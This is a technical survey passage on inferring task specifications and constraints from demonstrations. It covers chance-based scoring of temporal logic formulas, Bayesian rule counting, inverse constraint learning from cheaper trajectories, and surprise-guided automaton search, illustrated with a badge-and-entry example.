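score = n × [s ln(s/c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − c))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares two biased coins, one landing on "success" at the demonstrator's rate and the other at the chance rate.

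If every demonstration satisfies the formula, s is 1, the second term is zero and the score is n ln(1/c). In the laboratory this is the size principle again, since each satisfying visit is 27/6, or 4.5, times as likely under the intended formula as by chance.

The scoring rule gives a formula and its negation the same score. A demonstrator who always satisfies the formula always fails its negation, and these two results are equally unlikely by chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out the negation by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

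The next table converts each formula's score back into a likelihood factor, which is how many times more probable the demonstrations are under that formula than under random behaviour.

| Formula | Traces accepted | Factor after bew and bwe | Factor after adding wbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 27 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F e | 19 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| F b AND F e | 12 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 6 | 20.3 | 91.1 |
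| b AND F e | 5 | 29.2 | 5.3 |
| b AND F e AND F w | 2 | 182.3 | 29.2 |

After two demonstrations, the factors rise as the formulas get narrower, so b AND F e has a higher factor than the intended formula. Adding wbe as a third demonstration reverses their order. The narrower formula still has a factor of 5.3 because, under the model, the visitor could have been trying to satisfy b AND F e and succeeded only two times out of three.

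### The narrowest candidate gets the highest score

The pattern in the third column is a theorem. Suppose several formulas are nested, so that each accepts everything the previous one accepts and possibly more, and they all accept the same demonstrations. They then have the same s, and the narrowest has the lowest c. A lower c puts the chance rate further from the demonstrator's rate, so the narrowest formula always scores at least as high as the others.

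This makes the search much faster. Calculating a chance rate exactly can be slow, because it means counting all the ways random actions could satisfy the formula. The program therefore arranges the candidates by which implies which and works outwards from "false", the narrowest. At each formula it counts the accepted demonstrations, which is quick. If one of the formula's immediate narrower neighbours accepts just as many, the program skips the chance rate, since by the theorem the formula can't score higher than that neighbour.

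Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. The robot already had rules to reach a yellow recharging tile and never touch red lava. Its operator wanted to add another: after stepping in blue water, the robot must step on a brown drying tile before it recharges. The operator gave five demonstrations, and a small grammar supplied 930 candidates for the extra rule. The program calculated 172 chance rates, averaging 0.4 seconds each, and finished in about 95 seconds. It returned exactly the rule the operator wanted.

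The result is impressive because the learner neither saw nor invented failures, but it depended partly on the list of candidates, which contained the right answer and only formulas too short to describe five particular routes. If the candidates include a formula that accepts only the demonstrations, the theorem guarantees that no other candidate can score higher. After the demonstrations bew and bwe, that formula is b AND F e AND F w, with a factor of 182.3. After wbe is added, it is the intended formula plus "and wait at some point", which accepts exactly the three demonstrations and has a factor of 729, eight times that of the intended formula. Some later methods explicitly aim for narrow formulas. Here the preference for narrowness follows from the probability model, but the learner still needs a limit on which formulas it may consider.

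Habits are a problem even when the list is short. Each visit that starts with a badge favours b AND F e over the intended formula by a factor of 6/5, which compounds to 38 after 20 visits. A later exception may not be enough to reverse this. If 40 visits start with the badge and one is wbe, b AND F e is still favoured by 3.6 to 1, because the model's allowance for careless demonstrations lets it count this correct one as a slip.

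Charging for length is a natural way to stop the learner from memorising. In the 1990s, Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, derived nearly the same score for programs that learn logical rules, with such a charge included:

score = m ln(1/g) − size of the description

Here m is the number of examples and g is the rule's chance rate, the probability that a random instance satisfies it. A formula that lists 20 visits is very long, so it gets a large penalty. But the penalty doesn't help against b AND F e, which is both shorter and narrower than the intended formula.

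Muggleton also showed how much a learner can gain from assuming that examples are random. The learner knows how common each kind of instance is, and needs only a low average error on examples drawn at random from the target, rather than the exact identification that Gold's theorem concerns. Under some further assumptions, the expected error after m successes is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. With labelled successes and failures, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. For 100 examples, the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%, so including failures hardly improves the guarantee.

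Muggleton's experiments agreed with this. A program learned to classify animals, recognise illegal chess positions and parse simple English sentences, and it was about as accurate without negative examples as with them. Without them, it needed fewer examples in total for the animals and sentences, but more for the chess positions. In all of these tests a computer drew the examples at random, unlike a demonstrator with habits.

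### When the demonstrator slips

The 2018 model assigns probabilities to whole traces, as if the demonstrator could choose chance events as well as actions. This makes no difference in the laboratory, where the visitor's choices determine everything that happens, but it matters on a slippery floor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that the 2018 model underestimates the risk of slips, and so doesn't predict that the agent will correct its course after one.

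Their replacement has the agent choose one action at a time, knowing only what has happened so far. It works backwards from the end of the run:

- A finished run is worth θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
- Before a chance event, the value is the average over the possible outcomes.
- Before a choice, the value is a soft maximum, ln(e^Q₁ + e^Q₂ + …), where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the values of the available actions.
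- The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so it usually picks good actions but not always.

The number θ measures how reliably the agent pursues the task. The program adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one, then calculates how probable the demonstrated actions were.

The simplest way to calculate the probability of succeeding by chance is to examine every possible run, but the number of runs grows exponentially with their length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead store the possibilities in a binary decision diagram, a compressed tree that merges identical branches and leaves out choices that make no difference. Its size grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. In their test, the diagram for the complete task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

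The test used a similar grid with a time limit of ten steps and a 1-in-32 chance of slipping to the left at each move. There were six demonstrations, none of them labelled. One was a failure, because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The scores below are natural logarithms, relative to random behaviour:

| Candidate | Relative score |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
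| Recharge eventually | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The correct task came first, and a difference of 12 makes it more than 100,000 times as likely as the runner-up. But this test had only eight candidates, compared with 930 in the search.

The new model scores "avoid lava" far below "true". All six runs appear to have avoided the lava, so the older model could not have scored this formula below "true". The new score is probably lower because an agent that cared only about avoiding lava would have stayed well away from it, and the demonstrator did not. The new model therefore doesn't automatically favour the narrower of two formulas that fit the same runs. The score also depends on whether an agent pursuing the formula would have acted as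 the demonstrator did.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also gave both models a single failed run, in which the wind blew an agent off its path to a yellow tile. They fixed the assumed success rate at 90%. Under the new model, the true task was more than three times as likely as any alternative, but under the old one it was the least likely of all, below even "true". The old model's factor for a failed run is (1 − s)/(1 − c), which gets smaller as the task gets harder, regardless of whether the agent seemed to be attempting the task.

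### Which random behaviour?

Every chance rate depends on what counts as random. Suppose visitors wear their badges on a cord, so that somebody with no interest in the rules still shows the badge with probability 0.8 at each step and enters or waits with probability 0.1 each. The chance rates change a great deal:

| Formula | Chance rate, uniform | Chance rate, badge on a cord |
|---|---|---|
| F e | 0.704 | 0.271 |
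| F e AND F w | 0.444 | 0.054 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| b AND F e | 0.185 | 0.152 |

With uniform behaviour, each demonstration favours the intended formula over F e by a factor of 0.704/0.222, or 3.17. With the badge on a cord, the factor is only 1.69, because a badge before an entry is now much more likely by chance. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would then take six demonstrations instead of three.

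The choice of baseline can also change which formula does best. The formula F e AND F w, "enter at some point and wait at some point", accepts both bew and bwe and ignores the badge. It does much worse than the intended formula when the baseline is uniform behaviour, but better than every other formula in the table when the baseline is visitors who constantly show their badges, because those visitors rarely enter and wait on the same visit. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how people are assumed to behave when they are not demonstrating anything.

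A more recent method estimates chance rates for arrangements of objects. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, learn rules about packing boxes, such as "every orange touches another orange to its north or south". The program works as follows:

1. It finds the rules, up to a chosen length, that hold in every demonstrated box.
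2. It copies some of the boxes and moves every object to a random position.
3. For each rule, it measures the share of randomly placed objects that satisfy it, and counts this as at least 1%.
4. It multiplies these shares over all the relevant objects in all the demonstrations.
5. It keeps the rule if the result is below 5%, and joins all the rules it has kept with AND.

This method tests whether the demonstrations could satisfy each rule by coincidence. It doesn't search for the single best formula, so it doesn't automatically favor the narrowest one. It can be very cautious. In the laboratory, a random visitor enters so often that F e would need nine demonstrations before the probability of all of them satisfying it by chance fell below 5%. The rule NOT e U b, which a random visitor satisfies with probability 13/27, would need five.

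The cut-off is less strict than it looks if the program tests many rules. Out of 200 irrelevant rules that each have a 4% chance of holding in every box, about eight would hold, and the program would keep them all. Multiplying the shares also treats the objects as independent, which Cuellar and colleagues admit is not always realistic. Under the rule about oranges, for example, if a box holds two oranges and one touches the other on its north side, the other touches the first on its south side, so both satisfy the rule or neither does. If 10% of randomly placed oranges satisfy it, the true chance rate for the box is 10%, but the program calculates 1%.

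Cuellar and colleagues also acknowledge that people who follow no rule may not place objects at random. In their study with human participants, they found that randomly packed boxes were a reasonable substitute for boxes that people had packed without a rule.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a more realistic baseline. A model that handles images and text takes one to three demonstrations and writes candidate descriptions of the task as short programs. A robot planner then turns each description into possible movements. To score a demonstrated movement, the method compares it with others the planner might have proposed for the same plan, giving more weight to the more efficient ones. If most of these alternatives also satisfy the description, the description gets less credit. If the method weighted all the alternatives equally, this would be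 the size principle with the planner's proposals in place of uniform randomness.

After one demonstration, the system succeeded on new scenes 34 percentage points more often than a comparison method that also planned with a model of images and text but did not use this kind of inference. After three demonstrations, the gap was 28 points. The system also judges whether the demonstrator's plan was sensible, so these gains don't measure how much the better baseline alone contributed.

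### Counting rules instead of traces

Calculating a chance rate requires a model of how the world responds to random actions, and for a person laying a table there may not be one. In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, replaced the calculation with a count of the rules in the formula. Every candidate has the same template, three groups of rules joined by AND:

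- conditions that must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle
- subtasks that must eventually happen, if their preconditions are met
- pairs of subtasks that must happen in a certain order

The method is Bayesian, so each formula starts with a prior probability, which the demonstrations then raise or lower. The prior includes each possible condition and each possible subtask with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried several random generators for the order of the subtasks. One puts them all in a single sequence, another splits them into separate chains, and a third arranges them in trees, where a subtask must come before everything that branches off from it.

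A formula with N rules has 2^N possible patterns of kept and broken rules, and only one of them keeps every rule. If all patterns were equally likely, a trace would satisfy the formula by chance with probability 1/2^N. The likelihood uses this assumption, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N, and one that breaks any rule gets a small fixed value. Each extra rule counts as if it halved the set of accepted traces. Shah and colleagues took the idea from the size principle, citing Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999).

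In the laboratory, adding the ordering rule NOT e U b to F e increases the number of rules from one to two, so each demonstration favours the longer formula by a factor of 2. The exact factor for a uniformly random visitor is 3.17, because the added rule cuts the number of traces from 19 to six. With the badge on a cord, the factor would be 1.69. A factor of 2 is quite reasonable for a guess made without any model of random visitors.

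The count is less reliable when rules overlap. Adding F b to the intended formula excludes no further traces, since the ordering rule already requires a badge, but it doubles the likelihood again. Long sequences have the same problem because Shah and colleagues count every pair of subtasks. A fixed order of four subtasks contains six ordering rules, which multiply the likelihood by 64, but a random ordering would match it one time in 24. The method therefore overstates the evidence for long sequences, and a single run that matches by chance can look like strong evidence for a strict order.

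The template gives the right answer in the laboratory if badge and entry are the only possible subtasks. It can't express "at the first step", so b AND F e is excluded, and the strictest formula that fits bew and bwe is then equivalent to the intended one. But someone has to decide in advance that waiting is not a subtask. If waiting is allowed as a subtask, every demonstration that includes a wait doubles the support for requiring a wait.

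### Setting a table

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visits places and avoids threats. In one scenario, the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order. A likelihood based on counting rules recovered more of the task than one that only checked whether each demonstration satisfied the formula. The second likelihood tended to favour simple formulas with little content. In another scenario, three of five places had a fixed order, and the correct formula was among the five most probable once there were at least ten demonstrations. Learning took about ten minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

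In the real-world test, six people gave 71 successful demonstrations of laying a dinner table with up to eight items, while a motion-capture system tracked the items and the people's wrists. The correct specification was to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, place every item the meal required, and put down the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The correct specification was always among the five most probable with the prior that uses separate chains. With the prior that uses trees, the most probable specification after all 71 demonstrations wrongly added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon.

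Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke the fork rule. The rule described a habit, and the likelihood favors habits because each of the 67 demonstrations that kept the rule doubled its support. The rule would survive unless each violation reduced that support by a factor of more than about 110,000. Shah and colleagues wanted one violation to cancel four successes. For a formula with a dozen rules, that penalty is much heavier than a factor of 110,000, so the fork rule should have been rejected. They don't explain why it wasn't. The search sampled only 10,000 formulas and may have missed the better one. Alternatively, the constant they give for the penalty may have been too weak. Read as an ordinary number, it reduces the support for a formula of that size by a factor of only about 40 per violation.

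Shah and colleagues report that the learned specifications were more than 90% similar to the correct one. They measure similarity as the number of rules that two formulas share, divided by the total number of distinct rules in the two. The correct formula has 12 rules, counting the centrepiece, eight items and three ordered pairs. Adding the fork rule gives a similarity of 12/13, or 92%, even though the resulting formula rejects four of the 71 successful demonstrations. Shah and colleagues describe such extra orderings as harmless because a robot that follows them still lays the table correctly. But if the formula were used to judge other people's work, it would reject anyone who put the spoon down first.

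### Adding labelled failures

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to data that include real failures. The researchers simulated 24 air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft, and an expert judged whether each exercise had met three objectives. The learner, which used the prior with separate chains, trained on 18 exercises and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. The researchers repeated this until every exercise had been in a test group. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

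| Objective | Learned formulas | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 |
| Destroy the target on time | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 |

The neural networks mostly predicted whichever outcome was more common in training, so they were a weak baseline. The formulas did much better, scoring 0.918 to 0.959, when the researchers trained and tested on the same 24 exercises, but those scores measure fit more than prediction.

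Even with labelled failures, the formulas included rules unrelated to the objective. The formula for friendly losses correctly limited them to 25%, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and to release its weapons. Exercises with few losses usually included both. The likelihood makes such rules hard to remove. A failed run must break at least one rule. With N rules, 2^N − 1 of the 2^N patterns of kept and broken rules do so, which is nearly all of them once there are several rules. Adding a sixth rule therefore lowers the likelihood of each failure by less than 2%, while it doubles the likelihood of each success that keeps the new rule.

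## Treating cheaper behaviour as forbidden

Comparison with chance gives evidence in degrees, but a learner can return to definite labels if it is also given the quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, time or energy. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses the run that uses the least of this quantity while following the rules. Any physically possible run that uses less than the demonstrated one must then break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. These runs are invented negatives, but their labels are correct as long as the assumption about the demonstrator holds.

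### Obstacles inferred from shorter paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used this inference to find regions that a robot must avoid. Their learner knows the cost, how the robot moves, and where each task starts and ends, but not where the obstacles are. It works as follows:

1. Find a path that costs less than the demonstration and respects everything already known.
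2. Change the path in a random direction by a random amount, without leaving the set of cheaper paths, and repeat. This is called hit-and-run sampling.
3. Divide the map into cells, and mark every cell on a demonstrated path as safe.
4. Look for a way to mark the other cells so that every cheaper path crosses at least one unsafe cell.

If a cheaper path crosses ten unfamiliar cells, the program can infer only that at least one of them is unsafe. It therefore changes only short stretches of a demonstration, because if a single point has moved, that point must be the unsafe one.

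In a small test, the map had 25 cells and a U-shaped obstacle. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, which gives 2^25 possible maps (by coincidence, the same as the number of sets of laboratory visits that contain both demonstrations). Chou and colleagues counted how many maps still fitted after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that fit the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
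| Maps that also forbid every cheaper path | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Treating the cheaper paths as forbidden cut the final number of candidate specifications from 256 to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because no task has a cheaper path that crosses only one of the two cells still in doubt.

More generally, Chou and colleagues proved that the learner can be certain only about unsafe points within one time step of an obstacle's edge. A path to a point deeper inside has to cross other unsafe points first, so the learner can't tell which of them made the path forbidden. What the learner can infer also depends on what the demonstrator is minimising. If it is path length, the learner finds out nothing about a wall from a demonstrator who walks in a straight line beside it, since no shorter path exists.

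A follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), removed the need for explicit equations of motion.

### From obstacles to temporal formulas

Avoiding an obstacle is a rule that applies at every step. In 2020, Chou, Ozay and Berenson extended the inference to rules about what must happen and in what order, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They published a longer version in 2022 as *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*.

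Their learner must find both the formula and the regions its propositions refer to, such as the exact area that counts as "at the coffee machine".

To find the regions, they use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a small change could improve a solution. If the cost is path length, one can picture the path as a string pulled tight between the start and the goal. The string is straight unless something holds it out of line, so a bend shows that it is touching the edge of a region. The KKT conditions express this in four parts:

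- The path obeys every rule.
- Each rule pushes on the path with some strength, which may be zero. It can push the path towards the permitted side but never away from it.
- A rule pushes only where the path touches its boundary.
- At every point, the pushes exactly balance the pull towards lower cost.

An engineer normally knows the regions and uses these conditions to check a path. Chou and colleagues instead start with the path and the cost function, and use a solver to look for region boundaries that would make the forces balance. In their experiments, the regions are boxes. If the demonstrator was slightly careless, no boundaries will balance the forces exactly, so the solver finds those that come closest.

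The KKT conditions only concern small changes to a path. They can locate two regions that a robot went out of its way to visit, but they can't rule out a formula that requires only one of the visits, because skipping a visit is a large change. The learner therefore needs whole trajectories as counterexamples, which it finds in a loop:

1. Propose a formula and a set of regions that fit the demonstrations, satisfy the KKT conditions and reject every counterexample found so far. Start with the smallest formulas.
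2. Ask a planner, a program that computes routes, for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula at a lower cost than a demonstration.
3. If the planner finds one, add it to the counterexamples and return to step 1.
4. If no formula of the current size works, allow a larger one.
5. Stop when the planner can't improve on any demonstration.

Each counterexample refutes the current formula, like the failures that Kouteili and colleagues collected from their controllers.

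Because planning is slow, Chou and colleagues add a quicker check, which they call spec-optimality. If the robot made a detour to a region, but the proposed formula would still be true without that visit, the formula is probably wrong, since the demonstrator could have skipped the detour. They prove that the check never rejects the true formula when the demonstration has the lowest possible cost.

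### Seven cheaper visits

In the laboratory, let the cost of a visit be the number of actions other than waiting. Both demonstrations, bew and bwe, cost two. Seven visits cost less: www costs nothing, and bww, wbw, wwb, eww, wew and wwe cost one each. A successful visit needs both a badge and an entry, so all seven are true failures, and the learner has labelled them correctly without asking anybody.

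The next table shows the cheapest visit that each formula accepts. The planner can refute a formula only if that visit costs less than two.

| Formula | A cheapest accepted visit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | www | 0 | refuted |
| b | bww | 1 | refuted |
| F e | eww | 1 | refuted |
| F b AND F e | ebw | 2 | remains |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | bew | 2 | remains |
| b AND F e | bew | 2 | remains |

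The method correctly learns that the visitor needs both a badge and an entry, but it learns nothing about their order. Entering first costs the same as showing the badge first, so an efficient visitor with no rule to follow could have done either. The loop would return b AND F e, the smallest of the remaining formulas. This formula is too narrow, and only another successful trace could correct it.

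Chou and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated robot that had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. Given one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the best route would have been no shorter without it. They then added a demonstration on a different floor plan, where going to the goal first would have been shorter, and the learner found the complete formula.

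The same remedy would work in the laboratory. Suppose the learner compares behaviours by walking distance, and the badge reader is further down the corridor than the laboratory door. A visitor who follows the rule has to walk past the door and come back. Entering first and badging afterwards would be shorter, so the learner would label it a failure and reject F b AND F e, which allows it. The learner can infer a rule this way only when obeying it takes more effort than breaking it.

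### Experiments with robots

A simulated robot arm had to press the button on a tap, pick up a cup, and take it to a customer while holding it upright. Chou and colleagues recorded two people doing this in virtual reality and gave the learner approximate positions for the regions. The first formula it produced allowed the button and the cup in either order and required the upright position too late. The second still had the order wrong, and the third was correct. Each round took 30 minutes. Both people had also moved through a region that was irrelevant to the task, but the formula didn't include it, since passing through had taken no extra effort.

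In another simulation, a four-rotor drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner also had to infer how the demonstrator weighted distance against smooth turning. With one demonstration, it mistook the building for one of the regions to visit. With two or more, it found the correct formula, and with four it also recovered the regions and the weighting exactly. Solving the problem took 44 minutes.

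In the last experiment, the task was to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box without tipping it, and then deliver a packet of crackers. From a single demonstration in virtual reality, the learner found the correct formula on its 14th attempt, after five minutes. There were 15 propositions, nine of them about irrelevant objects such as a banana. A real robot arm then used the formula to carry out the task in a room with a different layout.

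This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Chou and colleagues sped up the search by giving the learner a fixed supply of operators: four ANDs, four copies of an operator they had defined for this task, one ordering operator and one "eventually". The correct formula uses all of these except the "eventually". They argue that a limited supply keeps irrelevant objects out of the formula, which is probably true, but someone with a new task would not know how many operators to provide. The learner also worked from a recording made in virtual reality, with the regions and the cost known in advance, and the real robot only carried out the resulting formula.

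The comparison with other methods that use only successes is also small, consisting of one toy problem in which a point detours to touch a box on its way to a goal. The competing program, TeLEx, looks for a region that fits the demonstrations tightly, and the box it returned depended on where its search ended up. The KKT conditions gave the right box. The example shows why knowing the demonstrator's cost function helps, but the problem was well suited to a method that uses it.

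### What the guarantees cover

Chou and colleagues prove that their loop is complete. If any formula in the search space accepts all the demonstrations and makes each of them the cheapest permitted run, the loop will return such a formula, and it will be as short as possible. The proof has three conditions:

- The planner always finds a cheaper trajectory if one exists.
- Each demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions.
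- The true formula, regions and cost are among the options the learner considers.

The planner in the robot experiments does not meet the first condition. It plans with a simplified model of the robot and then adjusts the result, so it can fail to find a cheaper trajectory even when one exists. When that happens, a formula that is too broad may not be ruled out. The guarantee of finding the shortest formula doesn't hold for the faster search in the delivery experiment unless someone tries every possible supply of operators.

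The loop may not return the intended formula even when all three conditions hold. In the laboratory, for example, b AND F e accepts both demonstrations and makes them as cheap as possible, so it meets the theorem's guarantee.

The other guarantee is about regions, and it applies when the formula's structure and the cost are already known. Several sets of boundaries may fit the demonstrations. The learner can list the points that lie inside a region under all of them, and these points are guaranteed to be inside the true region. The same holds for points outside. A cautious robot can then plan to pass only through points whose status is certain. Chou and colleagues have a similar result for their earlier method, provided that obstacles are not too thin. For continuous movement, the guarantee may hold only for a slightly enlarged obstacle, and in one experiment the learner marked some safe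 cells as unsafe.

### Demonstrators who waste some effort

People rarely find the cheapest way to do something. If a demonstration costs slightly more than necessary, some of the cheaper runs may be perfectly acceptable. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the minimum, and treat a run as a counterexample only if

cost of the run < cost of the demonstration ÷ (1 + δ)

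The drink experiment used a δ of 0.7, so a counterexample's cost had to be less than 59% of the demonstration's cost. A large δ protects against wrong negatives but leaves fewer labels. In the laboratory, all seven labels remain as long as δ is less than 1. At δ = 1, only www remains, and the smallest consistent formula is b.

To estimate δ, Chou and colleagues suggest having someone repeat a task many times and fitting a Weibull distribution, a standard model for minimum values, to the costs. The fitted distribution gives an estimate of the lowest possible cost. In a test with 25 simulated demonstrations, the lowest cost was 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The cautious end of the estimate was 3.248, which gave a δ of 0.008 when the correct value was 0.007. Slightly overestimating δ is safer than underestimating it, because an underestimate would let in wrong negatives.

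The 2018 method could also assign each route a probability of being unsafe instead of a definite label. Chou and colleagues tested this by asking people to steer a simulated car around a box and between some trees. If a person's route had cost c, any route with a cost below 0.9c was labelled unsafe with probability 1. Between 0.9c and c, that probability fell linearly from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest error in their experiments, which they expected because some of the labels were probably wrong. Other researchers model demonstrators as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose lower-cost behaviour but don't always.

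### When the cost leaves something out

A more serious error occurs when the demonstrator cares about something that the cost doesn't include. Suppose a visitor always shows the badge again after entering, as a courtesy to the guard inside. The only demonstration is then beb, which costs three. All 19 visits that include a wait cost less, so the learner labels them all as failures, although three of them (bew, bwe and wbe) are successes.

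The smallest formula that fits these labels is G NOT w, meaning the visitor must never wait. It rejects the three innocent shortcuts and accepts five real failures, including eee, in which the visitor enters three times without showing a badge. The learner has inferred a rule against waiting from a polite gesture and missed the rule about badges.

If the visitor sometimes left out the courtesy and performed bew, the learner would detect a problem, because no formula can accept both visits and also make beb the cheapest one allowed. When a person's habit is consistent, the learner has no such conflict to detect.

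Setting δ to 0.5 would solve the problem here, because only the seven visits that cost less than two would count as failures. But the learner would not discover this by asking for repetitions, which only reveal effort that varies between attempts. The visitor would perform beb every time at a cost of three, so the estimated minimum would also be three.

Learning the cost function from the demonstrations, as in the drone experiment, helps only if the learner has a term for the missing concern. The drone learner could adjust the weights of distance and turning, but it had no term for courtesy. The search over possible cost functions may also never finish. The cost function doesn't have to be exact, though. In the delivery experiment, it included a small penalty for holding an object, which Chou and colleagues could have made more than ten times larger without spoiling the result.

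Detours can also come from the equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers skilled people who reach the goal inefficiently because they control the robot through an interface that restricts their movements. A learner that compared their runs with everything the robot can do would infer that the more direct movements were forbidden. The learner should compare their runs only with others that were possible through the interface, which requires knowing the interface's limits.

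### Inverse constraint learning in 2025 and 2026

The general name for this problem is inverse constraint learning. Recent work has relaxed several of the assumptions, but it usually still assumes that the cost is known. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding the constraint that an expert obeys while maximising a known reward, which is equivalent to minimising a known cost.

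*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removed the need to know in advance how the robot moves by training a neural network to learn this from the demonstrations. The program then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, predicts what would have happened, and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. Another network learns the constraint, using these variations as its forbidden examples.

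They tested the method on five simulated robots, each with a hidden rule. Controllers trained with the learned constraint broke the rule on 35% to 97% fewer steps than controllers trained with the main competing method. The new method learned its constraint from successful demonstrations alone, while the competing method also learned from 200,000 recorded steps that could include violations. On three of the robots, the safer controllers earned less reward.

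Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is perfectly efficient and the predictions are correct, a more rewarding variation must break the rule at some step. In practice, both the movements and the later rewards are estimates. If the network wrongly predicts that a shortcut is possible, the program labels it as forbidden, even though it is only impossible and the states along it may be harmless. The training also raises the average danger score of the whole variation, although the proof shows only that at least one step breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations and found that a large share of the individual steps did break the rule.

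Noise is another difficulty, because the KKT conditions depend on knowing which boundaries the path touches, and a slightly noisy recording may show it just missing one. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) replaces strict boundaries with penalties, which tolerate such errors. The method did better than earlier relaxations on noisy demonstrations in three simulated systems, but it is designed to estimate the demonstrator's cost function when constraints are present, not to discover unknown rules.

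*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even when inverse constraint learning works, it recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. For a car, the failures might be collisions, but a careful driver also avoids states that make a collision inevitable, such as travelling at high speed a metre from a wall. The learned rule may be just as useful for the same car, but it would be too strict for a car with better brakes, which could safely enter some of those states.

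None of these changes helps when obeying a rule takes the demonstrator no extra effort, as with the order of badge and entry, so the learner needs a different demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner choose new start and goal positions where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty. The method still assumes that the demonstrator is approximately efficient, so a visitor with a courteous habit would mislead the learner from any starting point.

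## Conjecturing failures that make the demonstrations less surprising

When a demonstrator takes an unexplained detour, a learner can guess that one particular shortcut fails, without labelling every shorter run a failure. It can then check whether the guess makes the demonstrator's behaviour easier to explain, and withdraw it later if it doesn't help. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) call this approach Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) in *Surprise-Guided Search for Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*.

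Their example is adapted from the grid worlds of the 2018 and 2019 studies, in which a robot must avoid lava, reach a recharger and, if it gets wet, dry off first. The grid has 64 tiles, and at each step wind has a 1-in-32 chance of pushing the robot down, whichever way it tries to move. In the demonstration, the robot tries to move left, slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharger.

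If the task were only to avoid lava and reach a recharger, the visit to the drying tile would be surprising, because a direct path led from the water to a recharger. The detour makes sense if the direct path would have been a failure. DISS therefore labels that path a failure and looks for a simple task that fits the label, which can lead it to the drying rule.

### How the search works

DISS represents a task as a deterministic finite automaton instead of a formula. The automaton changes state as it reads a trace and accepts the trace if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. An automaton for the laboratory rule needs four states: nothing relevant has happened yet, the visitor has shown a badge, the visitor has entered properly (the only accepting state), and the visitor has entered too early.

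With four kinds of event, there are many more than 100,000 automata with up to four states, whereas the 2018 grid-world study had 930 candidates. Evaluating each automaton takes several seconds, so DISS needs a good way to choose which ones to try.

To evaluate an automaton, the program predicts how somebody pursuing that task would act. It uses the maximum-entropy policy, which is as random as possible for a given success rate, and calculates it with the same soft maximum as the 2019 method. The surprise of the demonstrations is the negative natural logarithm of their probability under this policy. A demonstration with a probability of 1/27 has a surprise of 3.3, and one with a probability of 1/6 has a surprise of 1.8. The program looks for an automaton with a low score:

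score = surprise + size ÷ 50

Size is the length of the automaton's description, also on a logarithmic scale. The search repeats these steps:

1. List the 20 simplest automata that fit the current labels, and pick one at random, favouring small changes from the previous automaton.
2. Calculate its maximum-entropy policy and its score.
3. If the score has improved, keep the automaton and its labels. If it has got worse, keep them only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on. This is simulated annealing, which accepts some bad steps early so that the search doesn't get stuck.
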